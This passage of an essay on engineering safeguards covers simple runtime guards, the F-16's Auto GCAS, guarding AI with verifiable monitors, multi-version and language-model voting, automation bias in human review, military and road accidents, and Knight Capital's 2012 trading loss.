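The same calculation also shows how the guard can fail, because its 50 m depends on braking at 5 m/s². On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 90 m to stop, and a guard that brakes at 50 m will also hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge this weakness: Simplex deals with software failures, but a physical failure can change how the system responds, and the original design may then not work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* adds that the guarantee holds only if the decision module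 and the simple controller run correctly.

Designers can allow for a wet road by assuming the worst braking they expect, but then the guard will brake for obstacles that the car could easily have avoided. For complicated systems, the recoverable states are hard to calculate. Engineers can map a set of them in advance, which makes the check fast but usually leaves out many recoverable states. Or the guard can simulate the recovery at every check, which handles changing surroundings better but becomes less accurate the further ahead it has to predict. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) takes the second approach for autonomous vehicles. Its guard computes all the positions the vehicle could reach within a short time, and switches if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe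 Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the checks that need the least computation are only as good as the calculations made beforehand, and become overcautious when these are restrictive.

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If the guard returns it as soon as the car is safe again, the complex controller may repeat the same command, and control then switches back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out machinery. The fallback can instead stay in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person approving the return. The fallback also has to be something the system can keep doing. A car can stop in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle and a spacecraft has to stay in a safe orbit.

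### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The best-documented safeguard of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on the F-16 in 2014 to keep pilots from flying into the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system continually projects the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

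Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. The warnings were correct, but the unconscious student could not act on them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at about the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

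The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gave a slightly higher count of 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

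Such a simple recovery works partly because the designers limited what the system tries to do. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Putting collisions last makes sense because pilots may switch off a system that interferes with them. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. The designers therefore had to find out how late a recovery could begin. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. For low flying, pilots can choose a setting with smaller safety margins, which gives less protection.

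Several interlocks keep the system from acting when it could do harm. It does not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It also does nothing if equipment it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. As a result, the system cannot protect an unconscious pilot if the navigation unit has failed.

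Air Combat Command reports that the development tests included 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. The failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18%, or one in 560, at 95% confidence, and that limit holds only if the tests resembled real emergencies. This rate is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. One in 560 would be excellent for a system that rescues pilots who would otherwise almost certainly die, but far too high for a safeguard that a machine needed every hour.

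The saves are strong evidence that a simple guard can act in time when people cannot. They are less direct evidence about guards over complex software, because the complex controller in these cases is a human pilot, who rarely flies on a collision course with the ground.

### A simple guard over a complex AI

Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in critical software, apply the idea to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They begin with the limits of testing. If a system has run for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about even. The standard for airliners is about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years.

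Airliners meet the standard because engineers also understand how the software works and have examined it for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if this examination makes engineers 95% confident that the software has no faults, then after n hours without a failure they can expect about 10n more. Nobody understands a neural network well enough to examine it in this way, so its developers have to rely mainly on tests. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose trusting the AI as little as possible and relying instead on a conventional guard that engineers can examine.

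A clear example is a drone that is flown by AI and is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems, which don't use AI, can track the drone's position and turn it back at the boundary. If these systems work and turn it back early enough, the drone stays inside however badly the AI flies.

A self-driving car is harder to guard. The rule "do not hit pedestrians" is simple, but applying it requires detecting pedestrians, which is one of the things the car needs AI for. If the guard relies on the AI's detections, it will miss any pedestrian the AI misses, and the car may hit someone even if the guard's rules are flawless. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

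Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, so it never determined where she was heading. There was plenty of time to stop, but the guard in the stopping-distance example would have lacked a reliable position and direction to put into the formula.

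One option is to give the guard its own, simpler sensors, such as a radar that triggers the brakes for any large object ahead. Engineers can verify such a guard, but it covers only some of the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and emergency braking doesn't help in many of them. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic braking systems worked fairly well against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A simple guard also brakes when it shouldn't. The main AI may correctly recognise an object as an empty cardboard box and plan to drive over it, while the guard detects an obstruction and brakes hard.

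So a designer can have a crude guard that engineers can verify but passengers may not tolerate, or a more refined one that itself relies on AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using both, in layers, as nuclear power plants do. There, one system runs the reactor, a second intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a third shuts it down if the second fails. In a car, a second AI with its own sensors could watch for danger and make gentle corrections, such as changing lanes to avoid the box. The crude guard would remain as the last resort, and the safety claim would rest on it alone. The middle layer would only have to make the crude guard's interventions rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

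This design is convincing where a simple guard can cover every serious danger, as it can for the drone. It is less convincing for the car, because the last resort still misses whatever it cannot detect, so the middle layer has to provide safety as well as comfort. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest avoiding the problem altogether by changing the task. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians.

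### Voting among several versions

A designer who can't build a simple guard may instead build several complex systems, give them all the same input, and use a small program to compare their answers and select the majority answer. Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace the use of differing computations to detect errors to an early nineteenth-century analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. Identical copies of a program help against broken hardware, but they all contain the same bugs, so separate teams have to write the versions.

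The attraction is in the arithmetic. Suppose three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, independently of one another. The majority can be wrong only if at least two fail together, and the chance of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. Voting has made the system more than thirty times as reliable as any of its parts.

Now suppose that each version still fails on 1% of inputs, but that on 0.2% of inputs all three fail together because of a shared fault, such as an error in the specification that every team worked from. Each version also fails independently on another 0.8% of inputs, and two or more of these failures coincide on about 0.02% of inputs. The majority is therefore wrong on about 0.22% of inputs, more than seven times as often as before. Adding more versions hardly helps, because even with a hundred, the shared fault would still give a wrong answer on 0.2%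 of inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, all from the same specification. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on only about 130 inputs.

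Voting made the programs much more reliable, although this result is sometimes taken as proof that voting is useless. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. In a group of three versions picked at random from the 27, at least two failed together on about 37 in a million on average, so voting reduced failures by a factor of roughly nineteen. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about one joint failure in a million, and anyone who relied on that figure would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of more than thirty.

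The students had not copied from one another, but some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers went wrong in the same places. Differences in difficulty alone can make the simple calculation far too optimistic. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and three versions each have an independent 10% chance of failing on any hard input and never fail on the easy ones. Each version still fails on 1% of inputs overall, but the majority is wrong on 0.28%, over nine times the 0.03% from the simple calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that some scenes are difficult for AI perception systems to interpret, and that no feasible amount of testing could show that several systems will fail on different scenes.

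The arithmetic for voting also leaves out the effort needed to write several versions of a program. Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diverse software is more robust, and the University of Illinois slides give the reasoning as a formula. They assume that a program's reliability over time t is e^(−kCt/E), where C is its complexity, E is the effort put into it and k is a constant. If three teams split the effort that one team would have had, the exponent triples for each version. A program that would have failed 10% of the time with the full effort becomes three programs that each fail 27% of the time, and their majority is wrong 18% of the time. The slides conclude that diversity does not improve reliability, and recommend a simple backup instead. But the same formula favours voting when the single program would already be reliable. If it would have failed 1% of the time, the three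 weaker versions together fail only 0.26% of the time, provided their failures are independent.

### Voting among language models

Language models make voting cheaper, because a developer can get five answers by asking one model five times, or by asking five companies' models, instead of hiring five teams. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system built on this in *The Six Sigma Agent* and present it as an application of HRO principles. They work at Lyzr, which sells AI agents. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

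1. A planning model breaks a job into small steps that each have one correct answer. Checking an invoice against a contract, for example, became eight steps, such as extracting the line items and verifying the tax.
2. Five models carry out each step separately. They can come from different companies.
3. Software groups answers with the same meaning, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as votes for the same thing.
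4. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a model picks the answer from that group that it judges most correct and complete. If not, the system asks four more models, and continues up to a total of thirteen.

Patel and colleagues start with a cheap model that gets 5% of steps wrong. They report that voting among five reduces the error rate to 0.11%, and that going up to thirteen when the vote is contested reduces it to 3.4 errors per million, which would make the system 14,700 times as reliable as the single model. They estimate that this costs 80% less than using expensive models.

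The researchers calculated these error rates from the formula for independent failures, according to an appendix, rather than by counting mistakes. (For thirteen votes the formula gives about 1 error per million; 3.4 is the manufacturing standard.) Demonstrating a rate of 3.4 per million by counting would have required nearly 900,000 steps in a row without an error. The calculation also assumes thirteen votes on every step, but the system usually stops at five. If each model independently errs 5% of the time, at least four of the first five will be wrong about 30 times in a million. If their wrong answers agree, as the formula assumes, they pass the 60% threshold and the system stops without collecting more votes.

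Correlation between the models' errors matters even more. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of repeated runs of one model, which fell to 0.18 when they varied the randomness of its answers and to about 0.08 when they used models from different families. They consider 0.08 harmless. But under their own formula for correlated errors, the failure rate is roughly the correlation multiplied by the single model's error rate, however many models vote. That is 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. Voting would then make the system about twelve times as reliable as one cheap model, a useful gain but more than a thousand times smaller than the one claimed. Patel and colleagues also state that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99, but solving the same formula for thirteen votes gives a limit of about 0.00005.

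Independent research has found that models' errors are correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones will reduce errors overall, but a vote may remove a smaller share of those that remain.

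The votes can still be useful as a warning. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, a customer's message included a report of a security flaw, and the models split three to two over whether it was "critical" or merely "high". Four more votes made it six to three for "critical", and the disagreement also prompted a person to review the case. A split vote is an easy way to spot a difficult or ambiguous step. But when all the models make the same mistake, the vote is unanimous and nobody gets a warning.

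## How much protection do people and procedures add?

Copies of a program share its faults, whereas people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a targeting program and a human crew each misidentify one aircraft in a hundred. If a thousand crews look at the same aircraft, perhaps ten will get it wrong, but a thousand copies of the program will either all be right or all be wrong. Scharre argued in the 2016 report on autonomous weapons that thousands of people across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

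People can also do things that nobody planned. Scharre describes an American attack on a mobile radar in Serbia in April 1999, in which an officer in an F-15E steered the weapon using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a new warning system reported five American missiles. Doctrine required him to report an attack. Petrov thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

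*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers usually treat human variability as a liability, although few of their own safeguards would work without it. But people only protect against software mistakes if they judge for themselves. If a thousand crews accept whatever the software outputs, they will all repeat its mistake.

### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why operators lose the ability to step in. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which are mostly rare and difficult. The operator then gets little practice at either kind of task.

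Bainbridge's main examples are industrial plants, where a practised operator changes the output with a few smooth adjustments. An operator who has only been watching tends to overshoot and correct too far the other way, and then cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or their own control is clumsy. Yet operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but there is no time to do that in an emergency.

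People have trouble paying attention to a display where little happens. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not do it for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

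An alarm can monitor the system instead of an operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, checking those decisions is what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", because the operator has no good way to judge which ones are wrong.

There is now some direct evidence that skills decline. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without the AI before and after its introduction, 1,443 in all. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload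 could explain part of the drop.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

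She also argues that training helps only when a failure leaves the operator enough time to respond. If a process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. If it fails somewhat faster, the operator may still have time for a response rehearsed until it takes no thought. When a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automated. If engineers cannot make that automated response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

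### What happens when people review an AI's output

Many organisations now have people check software's recommendations rather than take over its controls. Herrmann (2026) explains in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that an organisation can either use only AI that has proved highly reliable or use less reliable AI under strict human oversight. The second option works only if the overseers catch the AI's errors.

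The largest body of evidence on this is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better.

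A competent reviewer could add more errors than they remove. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time, and its reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overrules 4% of its correct answers. The remaining errors come to 2.5% of cases and the new ones to 3.8%, so the error rate rises from 5% to 6.3%. To lower the error rate, this reviewer would have to overrule fewer than about one in 38 correct answers. Wrongly overruling the program matters less if the reviewer can only stop an action and a wrong stop does little harm.

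The assumption that a reviewer catches half of the errors may be too optimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists score 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right score 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system.

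Teaching people about AI does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers put errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

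These results weaken Scharre's argument from human diversity, since reviewers who see the same wrong suggestion all shift in the same direction. They would stay more independent if they recorded their own judgement first, but then the software would save them little time. The experiments are also limited as evidence about accidents, because the participants met errors often, whereas the operator of a reliable system may go years without seeing one. On Bainbridge's account, that operator would probably do worse than the participants.

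### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to a summary by the Indian defence think tank CAPSS (2026), the US investigators concluded that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. They also thought that the Tornado's identification system, which answers a coded radio challenge to show that the aircraft is friendly, was probably not working. The British inquiry raised problems with the rules for firing, the criteria for classifying missiles, and training.

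Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire without a person's approval. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the operator accepted the wrong identification and approved the shot.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, puts much of the blame on the organisation. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. After the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to trust its automatic mode, used less experienced crews and gave them less training, most of it rote drills. Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper. An Army investigator who read the paper after the shootdowns said it had "predicted everything". Official policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but in Hawley's experience this could mean little more than having someone sit at the console. He argues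 that a system that needs human approval is in practice fully automatic if its crew is badly trained.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before Patriot fired. On 2 April radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. With no real target to hit, its missile locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Perrow's complaint that safety devices add parts that can interact also applies to this procedure, because the second look depended on an officer remembering, in a hurry, what a software setting would do.

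Scharre nevertheless counts the Patriot case in favour of human control. People halted the system after each mistake, whereas an autonomous version could have gone on shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. The comparison is fair, but people contained the failure only after eleven days and a second accident, and they did it by giving up most of the protection Patriot was there to provide. The Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

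The Army later taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its identifications. However, Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened training substantially and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests that departed from the script, crews still made the same kinds of mistake.

### Aegis after the *Vincennes*

The Navy's Aegis can do much the same things as Patriot, and it had already been involved in a worse accident. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. This time the crew mistakenly disregarded correct information. Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator had also linked the airliner to a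 military identification signal that most likely came from an F-14 on the ground at the same airport.

A lack of ordinary training does not explain this. The crew had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* (1988) reports that they had never before faced the psychological pressure of a real fight. They had been in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats minutes before the shootdown.

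The Navy responded with a long research programme on how teams make decisions under stress, which found that training and better decision aids each improved combat teams' performance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the Navy and Army came to use similar technology differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to check the contact. Army guidance from 2002, by contrast, made automatic engagement the default for Patriot.

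The Navy's approach may be safer, but two or three accidents are too few to tell. The services also faced different risks. In 2003 the Army had 60 Patriot batteries in an area where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so even a very small chance of error per aircraft could produce a shootdown. The Navy manual also requires a crew to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the right reply does not come, so a crew following it might have fired at the Tornado too.

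In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, fired on two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and shot one down, though its crew ejected safely. The ship had a built-in safeguard against this. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that the missile system automatically challenges a target before firing and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. But this safeguard does not protect an aircraft whose reply gets lost.

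The Navy's inquiry found repeated faults in the identification system and "numerous losses" of the data link that the ships and aircraft used to share their positions, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The inquiry also found gaps in the watch team's understanding. According to Station HYPO, both human and computer errors were to blame, and the ship might not have fired if it had followed its own procedures. The automatic block and the sailors who were supposed to back it up both relied on identification signals, so bad signals could weaken both safeguards.

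### Ding's reply

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns to the software development stage. His *Machine Failing* criticizes both theories of accidents for neglecting that stage.

The altitude display in the *Vincennes*'s combat system did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, wanted to add this, but his superiors refused. During combat, operators therefore had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the difference in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

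The computer may also have caused confusion by changing track numbers. By one reconstruction, it automatically gave the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard that the aircraft was descending. The 153-page official report on the accident refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

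Patriot's trouble identifying friendly aircraft was also an old problem that had appeared in exercises. Ding attributes both cases to "waterfall" development, in which the buyer fixes the requirements at the start and users try the product only near the end, when changes are expensive. He doubts that more experienced Patriot crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and poor information.

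Ding contrasts his other cases with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which worked closely with users. When the software began to fail under the load, the developers fixed it within 12 hours. Ding concedes that this was a single mission, and that mistakes would have had milder consequences than in the other cases.

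Three accidents and one success cannot show how often waterfall development leads to accidents, since much software developed the same way never hurt anyone. But Ding is persuasive about the *Vincennes*. A display of the rate of climb would have helped every crew, however tired or frightened, whereas training has to succeed with each crew.

### Two failures on the road

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a person in the driver's seat whose job was to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Uber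 had also programmed its software to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking hard, because it was worried about false alarms. It relied on the operator to intervene when automatic braking was disabled or delayed.

The operator was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three.

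The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety management. Some months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could show whether operators were paying attention, but rarely checked the recordings. It had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. So Uber had removed a built-in safeguard, assuming that a person would do its job, but had done little to make sure that person was able to do it.

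Ordinary drivers have the same difficulty. The US road safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Kahn and colleagues report that Tesla's president at the time had admitted in an email to missing motorway exits because he was absorbed in calls and messages. The crash figures do not show how often drivers stepped in and prevented a crash, so they cannot measure how much protection supervision adds.

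Waymo's driverless taxis show a different weakness, which is that remote staff can be overwhelmed when many cars ask for help at once. Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) describes what happened when a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes a car asked the staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

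Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a blackout raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait 15 minutes for an answer. This can happen even if every member of staff makes excellent decisions. A thousand people are unlikely to make the same mistake, but this is still a common-cause failure because a thousand cars can easily need the same few staff at once.

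Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It decided to move part of the staff's judgement into the software by giving the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

### Do the practices of high-reliability organisations work?

The accidents show what can go wrong when an organisation is careless, but they don't show that adopting the habits of an HRO would make it safe. The original studies of successful organisations can't show this either, partly because a good record can be luck. If 100 organisations each had a 5% chance of a serious accident every year, whatever their habits, about 60 of them would have no accident in ten years. A researcher who visited only those 60 would find things many of them had in common, and might mistake these for the reasons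 they had avoided accidents.

The organisations in the original studies were also unusually able to put safety first. Ding points out that many of the military operations studied, such as flying outside combat, protected safety from competing goals. Hawley says that Patriot units have never qualified as high-reliability organisations, and that several of the admired organisations had to build separate cultures that often put them at odds with the larger bodies they belonged to. A firm may find these conditions much harder to copy than the weekly safety meeting.

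Hospitals have provided the main test of whether other organisations can adopt these habits, since many have tried. Veazie, Peterson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the results in *Implementing High-Reliability Organization Principles Into Practice*. Broad programmes that ran for at least two years were followed by fewer serious safety events and better staff survey scores. But the evidence for each programme came from a single before-and-after study. A hospital that begins such a programme after an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway, because the next year is likely to be closer to normal.

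Larger studies have tested the surgical safety checklist, a much narrower procedure. The surgical team pauses at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals around the world. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers 101 hospitals that had adopted it under pressure from the provincial government. Deaths there went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the study was large enough to rule out a drop of nearly half like the one in the earlier study.

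One likely reason is that the eight hospitals had volunteered and had help from researchers, while those in Ontario had to meet a reporting requirement. Nearly all of the Ontario hospitals reported that their teams were using the checklist, but a team can tick every box without checking the patient's name.

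## What do failures at trading firms show?

Both designs are easier to study in detail at trading firms than in hospitals or on warships, because the firms' systems record every order and regulators have published minute-by-minute accounts of what went wrong.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On 1 August that year, its order router bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had ordered. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor soon took it over. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

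1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. Power Peg had a counter that added up the shares traded for each customer order and stopped the router once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines which function handles an order.
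4. From 27 July Knight copied the new code onto the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, which still had Power Peg on it.
5. On 1 August customers' orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending out orders for shares it had already traded.

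The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

Releasing the code in stages, as Google does with its canaries, did not reveal the mistake here. The exchange's programme had not started, so presumably no orders carried the flag yet.

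### What was missing from Knight's software

The most important gap was that Knight had no check that compared outgoing orders with customers' orders. Knight already had the information for such a check. Another part of its system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router.

Power Peg's old counter had done a similar job inside the control logic, but Knight accidentally disabled it while reorganising the code. This is a good reason to keep the guard separate, because a change to the router is then less likely to break it.

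Knight also had no limit on its total exposure that could block further orders. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

Senior staff noticed the account filling up as soon as the market opened. However, their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm when the firm exceeded them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so the staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

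Knight had automatic controls elsewhere. Several checked orders before they reached the router, so they could not catch a fault in the router itself. One trading group had software that shut down some of its strategies if they lost too much money. Knight therefore knew how to build such safeguards but had not put one where this failure occurred.

### What was missing from Knight's organisation

Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight did not require a second technician to review a release. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for releasing code, but the router's staff had none.

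Knight also missed a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the cause. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody had the job of reading them.

When the trouble started, the staff had no rule for when to disconnect the router. They looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting is often a sensible response to a bad release, but here the previous version contained the fault, so orders that reached those servers started Power Peg there too.

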